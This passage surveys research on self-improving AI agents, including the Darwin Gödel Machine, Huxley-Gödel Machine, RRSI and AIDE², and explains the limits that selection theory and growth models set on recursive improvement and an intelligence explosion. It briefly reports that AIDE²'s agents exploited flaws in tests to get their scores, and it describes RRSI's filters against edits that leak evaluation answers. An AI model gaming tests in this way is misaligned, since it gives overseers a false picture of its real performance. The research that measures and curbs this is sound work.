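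After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The search changed only the agents' harness, not the language model's weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits and powered the agents in the SWE-bench tests throughout. Later agents could view a file by line numbers and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent had to view and replace whole files. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. Human engineers use similar techniques, and the best agent performed about as well as the leading human-designed open-source agent.

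The new harness also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, solving 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent.

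Two ablations tested the design. In one, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version, so a bad edit made later progress harder. The full system could recover from such edits, and its best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. In the other ablation, the original agent wrote every edit, and progress slowed after a good start. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred high language-model fees.

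### Scoring lineages

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving its own code, because that is a coding task too. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) by comparing the score of each agent in a finished run with the best score among its descendants. In runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, a similar system, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that SICA's developers had reported a rise from 17% to 53% on some SWE-bench tasks.

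The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by their lineage scores. An agent's lineage score is the share of tests passed, counting all tests run on the agent and its descendants.

Suppose agent A passes 20 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 90 of 140, while agent B passes 30 of 60 and its descendants pass 40 of 140. B's own score is higher, at 50% against 33%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would still usually choose A as the next parent, because A's lineage (A and its descendants) has passed 110 of 200 tests, or 55%, and B's has passed 70 of 200, or 35%. The choice is partly random, especially early in the run and for lineages with few tests, so an unlucky start does not rule a lineage out.

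Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 between the lineage score and the best descendant's score. To keep the comparison fair, they excluded the branch containing that descendant from the lineage score. These correlations are weighted towards agents that were tested more. With equal weights, the lineage score's lead shrinks on SWE-bench (0.51, against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine) but grows on Polyglot.

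In a direct comparison, all three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each system had 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, although SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. The top two differ by only two tasks. The difference in computing time is clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. Part of that saving comes from better scheduling, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs many steps in parallel and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

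A longer run used all 500 tasks and 8,000 tests, and raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, about the same as the 39.6% scored by a leading human-designed agent using the same model. This system also leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

The name refers to a theorem by Wang and colleagues, which shows that a system with perfect knowledge of each lineage's prospects could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. In practice, the system can only estimate those prospects from a limited number of tests.

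### Overfitting to the evolution tasks

Some systems lose much more of their gain on new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) collected such cases in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of 114 studies of self-improving systems. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another coding agent that rewrites itself, rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. A harness evolved in the same study with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method lost 3.4 points on one of those benchmarks.

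*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Google, restricts both the edits and the selection to try to prevent this. Each candidate may contain only a few separate edits, which makes it easier to tell which one helped, and the limit falls during the run. Before any test, a language model reads the edits and rejects those that contain names, values or answers from the evolution tasks. The researchers also test the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varies by chance. A new candidate cannot replace the current one if its score is below the best so far by more than that amount. Candidates that use more tokens must score higher to justify them, and the search tries to delete parts that no longer help.

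RRSI evolved harnesses for Claude Opus 4.8, whose weights stayed fixed. On the tasks that guided the search, scores rose by 6.0 points for work in a computer terminal, 4.9 for engineering design and 1.1 for legal work. All the held-out scores also rose, including gains of 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.3 on a second engineering benchmark. According to Chen and colleagues, a version without RRSI's restrictions had the highest score, 92.8, on the tasks that guided its search, but its average on other benchmarks stayed within a point of the original harness's.

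### AIDE²

In September 2026, the company Weco AI introduced AIDE², which evolves agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a goal, such as training a more accurate model. It edits the program repeatedly until it has spent a fixed amount of money on language-model fees and running its programs. The agent sees a public score for each version and finally submits one, which the system scores on private data. An agent's grade is its average private score over a fixed set of tasks that involve training models, solving contest-style optimisation problems or improving harnesses.

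In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. If the new agent gets a higher grade, it becomes the one to rewrite next.

The fixed budget prevents an agent from getting a better grade just by spending more. The private data make it harder to win by overfitting to the public score. The private data mattered because about a quarter of the rejected agents that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

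The main run lasted eight days and covered 100 candidates: the initial agent and 99 proposed rewrites. The system accepted seven of the rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A human-engineered agent that Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749. The system accepted two rewrites in a second run and four in a third.

The number of accepted rewrites is, by itself, weak evidence of improvement. Chen and colleagues calculate what would happen if rewrites made no difference and scores varied independently by luck. The second candidate would have a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third one in three, and so on. Adding these chances gives an average of 4.2 accepted rewrites out of 99. Three such runs would average about 12.6 in total, and the three AIDE² runs accepted 13. Real rewrites often make an agent worse, so luck alone would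 probably produce fewer than 12.6. Still, evidence of real improvement has to come from tasks the search never used.

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on such tasks.

| Benchmark (higher is better) | Initial agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest optimisation problems | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
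| FML-Bench, machine-learning research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, improving a weather model | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both evolved agents beat the initial one on all four benchmarks, so the search found real improvements. Their lead over the human-engineered agent is less consistent. It is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent did no better there than the simple initial agent. On FML-Bench, both evolved agents are level with the human-engineered one. On MLE-Bench, the step-47 agent has a small but fairly clear lead, whereas the step-85 agent's lead could be luck. The weather result comes from one task with three attempts per agent. The evolved agents also exploited flaws in a test less often to get their scores, with the rate falling from 55% to 32% on a separate set of tasks.

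The agent from step 85 differs from the initial one mainly in how it searches and what it puts in its prompts. The initial agent always worked on its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts descended from one draft. The evolved agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, according to how well each has done. Every five steps, it also takes the best program so far and continues it under a different strategy.

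The initial agent put its whole history into each prompt, and some of its runs stopped because the prompt no longer fit in the language model's context window. The evolved agent uses a short summary instead, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. On a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts. If at least 15% of its programs have bugs, the evolved agent adds up to three recurring error messages to the prompt. It also repaired a scoring script that failed completely whenever one test case crashed.

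Not every change helped. The agent gained a rule to avoid choosing programs that scored well by luck, but a later check showed that the rule had never changed which program it chose. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts produced the gains.

The evolved harness sometimes made up for a weaker model. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 using the evolved harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 using the initial one. But on MLE-Bench, the evolved harness gave Fable 5 no clear benefit.

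### Repeated and recursive improvement

The eight-day AIDE² run was repeated improvement more than recursive improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing for this by whether the changes a system keeps affect how it produces the next ones, and in this run they did not. The same human-engineered agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites and stayed unchanged while the agents it rewrote got better. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) notes that RRSI also keeps its outer procedure fixed.

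The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to recursion because each agent edits its own code, so a better file editor can help with the next edit. But its archive rules and the step that proposes new features are fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that goes further within a single task. As it searches for a better program, it can change how it chooses parents, what it remembers and how it diagnoses its own failures, though it can't change the official evaluator. On ten contest problems, its average score was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, which can revise fewer parts of its search.

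A system that can change its improvement procedure may not make that procedure better, and a rising score does not show that it has. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.8 to the score of the first, which is easy to improve, but only 0.1 to the score of the second, which is hard. If an early improver works on the hard system and a later one on the easy system, the later improver looks eight times as good, although the two improvers are equally capable.

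In the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation, the original agent wrote every edit, and that run soon had different agents to work on from those in the full run. Comparing the two runs suggests that letting the editor change is useful over a whole run, but it does not measure how much better a later editor is than an earlier one. A swap test measures this by giving both editors the same starting system and budget, then comparing the systems they produce.

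### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test, which they call the ignition test. All six runs started from the agent from step 47 of the main run and lasted 50 steps. In three runs, that agent also drove the outer loop, so it rewrote its own code. In the other three, the human-engineered agent did the rewriting, as it had in the main run.

Runs driven by the discovered agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those driven by the human-engineered agent ended at 0.782. The discovered agent's average reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent.

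The difference of 0.002 is too small to mean anything. In the main experiment, Srikanth and colleagues treated differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between individual agents as noise. A research agent's results also vary each time it attempts a task, and one lucky grade can change the direction of all later rewrites.

More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If the final grades of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, then with three runs on each side, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.008. Only a gap of roughly 0.016 or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance, and that is more than a fifth of the gain in the eight-day run. Detecting a gap of 0.005 with similar confidence would take about 32 runs on each side. Each run would last about four days if 50 steps take half as long as 100.

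The discovered agent may therefore be slightly better, slightly worse or equally good at improving agents, but the test suggests that it can do the job without a large loss of quality. Both groups also ended close to the 0.778 that the original run had reached, and the tasks may leave little room for higher grades. If so, even a much better improver would finish at about the same level, and its advantage would appear in how quickly it got there. The difference between 20 and 40 steps is therefore worth testing again, though with three runs on each side it could easily be luck.

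Evidence of recursion would have been a repeatable lead for the discovered agent, larger than the variation between runs, in either the final grade or the number of steps needed to reach a given grade. The agents it produced would also have had to do better on held-out tasks. Another useful comparison would use the initial AIDE² agent to run the outer loop. If the step-47 agent did better in that role, the rewrites would have made the agent better at improving agents, even if it only matched Weco's human-engineered one.

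A lead in one swap test would show that one improver is better than another. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to put the best agent from that test in charge of the next round, repeat the comparison, and find that the advantage kept growing.

### Swap tests in other systems

Few studies have run a proper swap test. Of the 114 that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 90 describe their systems as recursively self-improving, and 26 of those claim that the improvement procedure itself got better. Nearly all of the 26 report some related comparison, but only four gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget.

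Three of the four found that the later improver did better. One was *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), whose system works on three levels. The lowest changes an AI system, the middle one selects which kind of change to make next, and the top one revises the rule for making that selection. The researchers used the original improver on one copy of a released system and the updated improver on another copy. The original added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2, on data kept separate from the search.

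The fourth study tested the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, by applying it to itself. The self-improved version was better than the original when it used GPT-4, but not when it used the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

The MetaRSI result is direct evidence that a system can produce a better improver. It compares only two versions, so it doesn't show whether the next update would add another 2.3 points, more, or nothing.

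## What theory says about the limits of selection

Swap tests compare one or two generations of improvers, so they cannot show how long the gains would continue. Mathematical results can apply to searches nobody has run yet, and several set limits on what selection can achieve. Each depends on assumptions about where the candidates come from, how the evaluator scores them, or which changes the search allows.

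### Information from selection

Keeping k of N candidates supplies at most log₂(N/k) bits of information about what makes a good candidate. One bit halves the possibilities. With 100 candidates, the limit is one bit when 50 are kept, about 2.3 bits when 20 are kept, and about 6.6 bits when only the best is kept. Raising the limit by one bit requires twice as many candidates for the same number kept, so going from the best of 1,000 to the best of 2,000 takes 1,000 more tests to add at most one bit.

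NASNet's search space contains 3 × 10²⁹ descriptions of a pair of cells, so picking out one takes about 98 bits of information. A tournament of 25 supplies at most 4.6 bits, so a search that relies only on such tournaments needs at least 22 of them to find a particular description. If one description in a million were good enough, finding a good one would take only about 20 bits.

This limit covers only the information from selection. Lehman and colleagues used a language model that fixed five bugs in one edit. The model already had relevant knowledge from its training, so the search did not have to obtain that knowledge through tests.

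### The best of many candidates

The winner's lead over the average candidate also grows slowly as the number of candidates rises. If the candidates' quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. The best of ten lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. For a large number of candidates N, the lead grows roughly as √(2 ln N), and even the best of a million is only about 4.9 standard deviations ahead.

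These figures describe a single round. Evolution can gain more because each round starts from the previous round's winner. If children varied around their parent as widely as the first candidates varied around their average, ten rounds of 100 candidates would gain about 25 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for one round of 1,000.

Most mutations do harm, so the average child is worse than its parent. Suppose it is two standard deviations worse. The best of ten children is then usually worse than the parent, and the best of 100 beats the parent by about 0.5 standard deviations on average. If a better source of mutations raised the average child by half a standard deviation, the average gain from the best of 100 would double to about 1.0 standard deviations. Matching that with the old source would take about 450 children.

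The slow growth also depends on candidate quality following a bell curve. In some other distributions, a few candidates are far better than the rest. For example, if the share of candidates above a given quality is inversely proportional to the square of that quality, testing a hundred times as many makes the best one about ten times as good. Nobody knows in advance which distribution a new search space has.

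### Winners of noisy tests

A measured score combines a candidate's true quality with an error, and the winner of a noisy test is usually lucky as well as good. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is, on average,

(true spread)² / [(true spread)² + (noise spread)²]

where each spread is a standard deviation. When the two are equal, the measured scores have a spread √2 times the true one. The best of 100 therefore appears 2.5 × √2 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Only half of that lead is real, so a retest would show a lead of about 1.8.

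| Candidates | True lead of the winner, no noise | Apparent lead, noise equal to true spread | True lead, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Repeating each test can be a better use of compute than testing more candidates. In this example, testing 400 candidates once each gives a winner whose true lead over the average candidate is 2.1 standard deviations. Testing 100 candidates four times each uses the same number of tests and gives a lead of 2.2.

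The problem tends to get worse during a search. As the population fills with similar candidates, their true quality varies less, but the noise in their scores stays the same. If the spread in true quality falls to a quarter of the spread from noise, only about 6% of the winner's apparent lead is real. The record score can then keep rising for many rounds while the candidates hardly improve.

Repeating a test removes random errors, but not the error that arises when a candidate has adapted to the particular tasks in the test, because that error is the same every time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that researchers at Google used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple starting design and the best possible probe performance. The researchers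 usually began with a small run, then checked held-out measures and worked out why these lagged behind the measures that the search was optimising.

### A limit on speeding up one routine

Amdahl's law describes the limit on how much faster a process can get when only one part of it speeds up. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total time is (1 − p) + p/s of the old one. The share of time saved cannot exceed p, however large s is.

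Amdahl's law explains why making a matrix routine 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, as Google DeepMind (2025) reported. Running the routine 1.23 times as fast reduces its running time by about 19%. For that saving to equal 1% of total training time, the routine must have taken about 5.3% of the total.

Alexander Novikov, a researcher at the company, told VentureBeat that the team had improved the routine's running time by 23%. If he meant that the running time itself fell by 23%, the routine's original share was about 4.3%. On either reading, further work on this routine could save at most another three or four percentage points. The 1% saving is also rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the routine's share was between about 2% and 8%.

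That cap applies to only one routine. Ten routines that each took 5% of training time, each made 1.23 times as fast, would together save about 9%. A better optimiser or architecture could reduce the number of training steps, which would shorten every part of the work. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also suggested new strategies for compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, which cut the storage space software needs by nearly 9%. The limit on the matrix routine does not apply to this saving, although the saving does not shorten training.

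### Which goals selection can reach

Repeated rounds of selection may not reach a particular goal in a reasonable time, even if each round brings some gain. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) proposes a mathematical definition of the goals that selection can reach.

The goal in his model is an ideal function, which gives the best response to every combination of n yes-or-no conditions. A candidate gains a point when its response matches the ideal and loses one otherwise, and its performance is its average score. In each generation, the process tests a limited number of mutants on a limited sample of combinations. It keeps one that is clearly better than the parent or, if none is, one that is about as good.

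Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process can reach nearly perfect performance on any function in the class, from any starting point, with polynomial resources. The population and the number of generations may grow like n² or n³, where n is the number of conditions, but not like 2ⁿ. With 50 conditions, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵.

He proved that simple "and" rules, such as "respond only when conditions 1 and 4 both hold", are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally likely. A mutation adds a condition to the rule, removes one or swaps one for another, so with n conditions to choose from, a rule has about n² mutants. The helpful ones improve performance enough that a limited number of tests can detect the gain.

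Parity rules are not evolvable under the same assumptions. A parity rule responds when an odd number of the conditions in a hidden subset are true. A guess at the subset that is wrong about one condition agrees with the ideal exactly half the time and scores zero, and so does a guess that is wrong about 20. With 50 conditions, there are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, and the score doesn't indicate which one is right until the search happens to hit it.

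Yet parity rules are easy to learn in other ways. Each example with its correct response gives one equation about the hidden subset, and slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough to solve for it. Selection fails because it reduces all the examples to one overall score. Many recent searches use more information than this score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model reads the logs of an agent's individual failures before it proposes a change, so Valiant's negative result does not directly apply.

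The result also concerns a single stage with a single goal. Valiant suggests that biological evolution went through a series of goals, each of which became reachable because of the environment and what earlier stages had produced. Search designers can do something similar by starting with easier tests. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) describes the theory as largely untested empirically, so it is unclear how well it predicts real searches.

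### Hard fitness landscapes

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible design and treats designs one mutation apart as neighbours. A peak is a design that no single mutation can improve, though higher peaks may exist elsewhere. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, showed that a population can take far longer to reach even a nearby peak than biologists have often assumed.

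A standard model of evolution has n genes, each with two variants. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and those of K other genes. If K is zero, each gene has a best variant regardless of the others, so at most n improving mutations lead to the highest fitness. If K is two or more, some fitness landscapes have starting points from which every path of improving mutations to a peak takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.5, a landscape with 100 genes could require more than 10¹⁵ steps. This theorem does not give the value of c, so we cannot use it to predict the length of any particular search.

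Kaznatcheev also proved, more broadly, that no efficient method can quickly find a peak on every landscape with K = 2, even if it uses large populations, recombination or moves that are not uphill. The proof assumes that some problems of finding a local peak have no polynomial-time solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

A landscape can be slow to climb even if it has only one peak. On some single-peaked landscapes, every point has an uphill path to the peak of at most n steps, but a population that takes improving mutations at random will almost certainly miss it. The number of steps the population needs grows exponentially with the cube root of n.

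These are worst-case results about landscapes that do not change. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, Kaznatcheev (2019) calls the prevalence of hard landscapes in nature an open empirical question. The theorems also don't show how common such landscapes are in AI design.

How long an uphill search can take depends on how the parts of a design interact. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) shows that if the interactions form a tree, a network without loops, every uphill path is short, with at most 5,050 steps for 100 genes. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) constructed a landscape with only slightly more complex interactions, a chain of blocks with eight variables each, where every uphill path from one starting point is exponentially long. Efficient algorithms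 can still find the highest peak on such landscapes by using the structure of the interactions instead of climbing.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues found in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) that on many fitness landscapes, the time needed to find a new biological function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence. The growth is only polynomial if some process keeps producing new starting sequences close to the target. A language model that begins with a nearly correct program may give a search a similar advantage.

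A peak that takes a very long time to reach may still be high. Kaznatcheev points out that a population on a hard landscape can keep improving because it never runs out of uphill steps. Biologists have followed *E. coli* bacteria for more than 50,000 generations in a constant environment and still find small gains in fitness. For AI, a hard landscape could therefore mean a long series of improvements, though the theorems do not establish how large or frequent they would be.

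### Changing what the limits hold fixed

Each of these limits assumes that the source of mutations, the evaluator or the search space is fixed, but researchers can improve all three. Better language models let AlphaEvolve use far fewer samples than FunSearch. More accurate scores made ENAS's search much more effective. Broadening the formulation of the uncertainty inequality brought far larger gains than searching within the old one.

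Selection does not automatically produce such improvements. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* describes simulations in which mutation rates could themselves evolve. On landscapes with many peaks, the rates typically fell too low for the best long-term progress, because selection favoured candidates that avoided immediate harm. Programmers have had similar trouble with searches that adjust their own mutation rates. These worked on toy problems but generally settled on poor rates in more complex ones.

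A limit on scores also does little to limit capability, because the same gain in score can reflect a large or small gain in capability. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps in a row without a mistake. Raising its success rate per step from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point, but raises the share of tasks it completes from 13% to 37%. Conversely, a harness can gain many points by adapting to its test tasks while improving little at anything else.

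The choice of scale can decide whether progress seems to explode. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, notes that if an argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail when that measure is rescaled, perhaps logarithmically. For example, a quantity that doubles every year rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A forecast therefore needs a measure tied to something people care about, such as which tasks a system can complete.

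### Natural evolution as an outer bound

Since the theorems set no ceiling on capability, some researchers have turned to natural evolution, the one process known to have produced human intelligence. If they could estimate how much computation it used, they might have an upper limit on what an artificial search would need.

Chalmers argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and probably much faster. He adds that if artificial evolution produced such intelligence, people could probably improve the algorithm and keep running it, leading to greater-than-human intelligence. He acknowledges the objections that natural evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to reproduce, but thinks the argument still has some force.

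Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate the neurons of all animals over a billion years of evolution in a single year. They started with about 10¹⁹ living insects, gave each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied the result by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons.

The computing power needed depends on how much detail each simulated neuron requires. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). The lower figure seems too low for their own inputs, since even their simplest models use about one operation per neuron per second, which gives 10³⁴ FLOPS. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOPS. They assumed a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, and at that rate reaching even 10³¹ would take a century.

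An artificial search could avoid much of the work natural selection did, such as developing immune systems and other traits unrelated to intelligence, and repeatedly producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, avoiding such waste could reduce the computing power needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Applied to their published range, those reductions leave anything from 10⁶ FLOPS, roughly a desktop computer of 1990, to 10³⁹ FLOPS. That range is too wide to give a useful limit, and it also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which already existed in nature.

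Estimates of how much search it takes to evolve intelligence could be far too low if they are based on Earth alone. As with noisy winners, the problem is a selection effect, because people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if this happened on just one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there. An artificial search might then have to simulate vast numbers of planets to get the same result.

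Shulman and Bostrom consider two ways of reasoning about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some relevant kind. Every civilisation arises on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is not evidence of how hard it was. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist. This strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, but many philosophers find it hard to accept that the conclusion holds almost regardless of the biological evidence.

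With self-sampling alone, the evidence has to come from details of Earth's history that observers would not necessarily find. One such detail is that complex learning, memory and tool use evolved separately in octopuses, crows and elephants. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Going from a simple nervous system to fairly sophisticated behaviour therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited the same early nervous system, which may itself have been a lucky accident, and their evolution does not show that the final step to human intelligence was easy.

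The timing of human evolution is another clue to how hard intelligence is to evolve. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among planets where all the steps happen in time, the share that finish within the first 80% of the habitable period is 0.8ⁿ. Humans appeared at about that point if Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish by then, but with 20 steps only about 1% would. Earth's timing is therefore evidence against a long series of hard steps, but a single step could still be almost impossibly unlikely.

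In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy used a similar calculation in a draft report on when AI might transform the world. One of her estimates, the evolution anchor, put the total computation in the nervous systems of humanity's ancestors and other animals of their time at about 10⁴¹ operations. She treated it as a soft upper limit on the computation needed to train an AI that could transform the world, and gave it 10% of the weight in her forecast. Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count gives a similar total, about 3 × 10⁴¹, with their simplest models.

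Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and prominent critic of such forecasts, objected in 2021 that biology and engineering use resources so differently that we can infer little about one from the other. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have predicted human-level AI for the year when computers first had 20 watts of power. This is a strong objection to using evolution's computation as a best guess, but a weaker one to using it as an upper limit, since an efficient method could need less. The selection effect and the omission of the environment's computation are more serious problems for an upper limit, because both could raise the true figure above 10⁴¹.

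For many abilities, Cotra's figure has turned out to be far too high. By outside estimates, the largest training runs up to 2025 used less than 10²⁷ operations, under a hundred-trillionth of that figure, and produced models that write working programs. Those models didn't have to repeat the whole evolutionary process because they learned largely from human writing, which already contained much of what biological and cultural evolution had produced. Even a reliable evolution anchor would limit only the computation needed to reach human-level intelligence once, not how quickly such a system could then improve.

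## From single speed-ups to a rate of progress

A faster matrix routine gives a one-time reduction in training time. Progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next ones by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them. Economists who study research describe both effects with a single equation, which also applies to AI software.

### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much a laboratory can do with a fixed set of chips, and let E be research effort. In the model, A grows at the proportional rate

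c · E^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52% instead of 100%. This can happen because some researchers duplicate each other's work, for example. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate from the same effort by about 29%.

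As long as people do the research, research effort E rises mainly through hiring. If AI does the research, better software also raises E, because the same chips can do more research. The simplest assumption is that E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

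Suppose the first doubling takes one year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | About 7% shorter | The same | About 15% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.54 years | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold gain) | 11 years | 20 years | 101 years |

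In the first case, the equation eventually allows infinitely many doublings in less than 15 years. No physical system could do that, so the exponents would have to change at some point. The model can describe a period of progress but not how it ends.

Small errors in the exponents can reverse the forecast. Suppose researchers estimate λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each with an independent standard error of 0.1. The estimated difference, λ − β, is then 0.1, with a standard error of 0.14. The chance that β is larger than λ, which would mean progress slows down, is about 24%. The chance that the difference is 0.2 or more is the same, and the thousandfold gain would then take less than six years.

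The assumption that E rises in proportion to A may also be wrong. An agent that writes better programs isn't necessarily better at improving AI systems, and in the ignition test an evolved agent showed no clear advantage over a human-engineered one at this. If E rose only with the square root of A, λ would have to be more than twice β for progress to accelerate.

### Estimates of the exponents

Researchers can rarely estimate λ and β separately from historical data, but their ratio is easier to find. If a technology improves at a steady rate while research effort keeps rising, the extra effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty. The ratio λ/β then equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. A ratio above 1 means progress would accelerate if effort rose in proportion to the technology.

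Computer chips are the best-known case. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued only because the industry put in far more labour and money. Over those 43 years, effort doubled about 4.2 times and the number of transistors about 21.5 times, or about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort.

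Ideas clearly were getting harder to find in the chip industry, which Bloom and colleagues studied, but a ratio of 5 is still far above the level needed for progress to accelerate. Progress would have sped up if chips had done their own research and research effort had risen with the number of transistors. For the US economy as a whole, the same group's estimates give a ratio of only about a third.

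Estimates for software lie closer to the threshold. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, put the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, both with wide margins of error. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggested a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The first case in the table uses that middle value.

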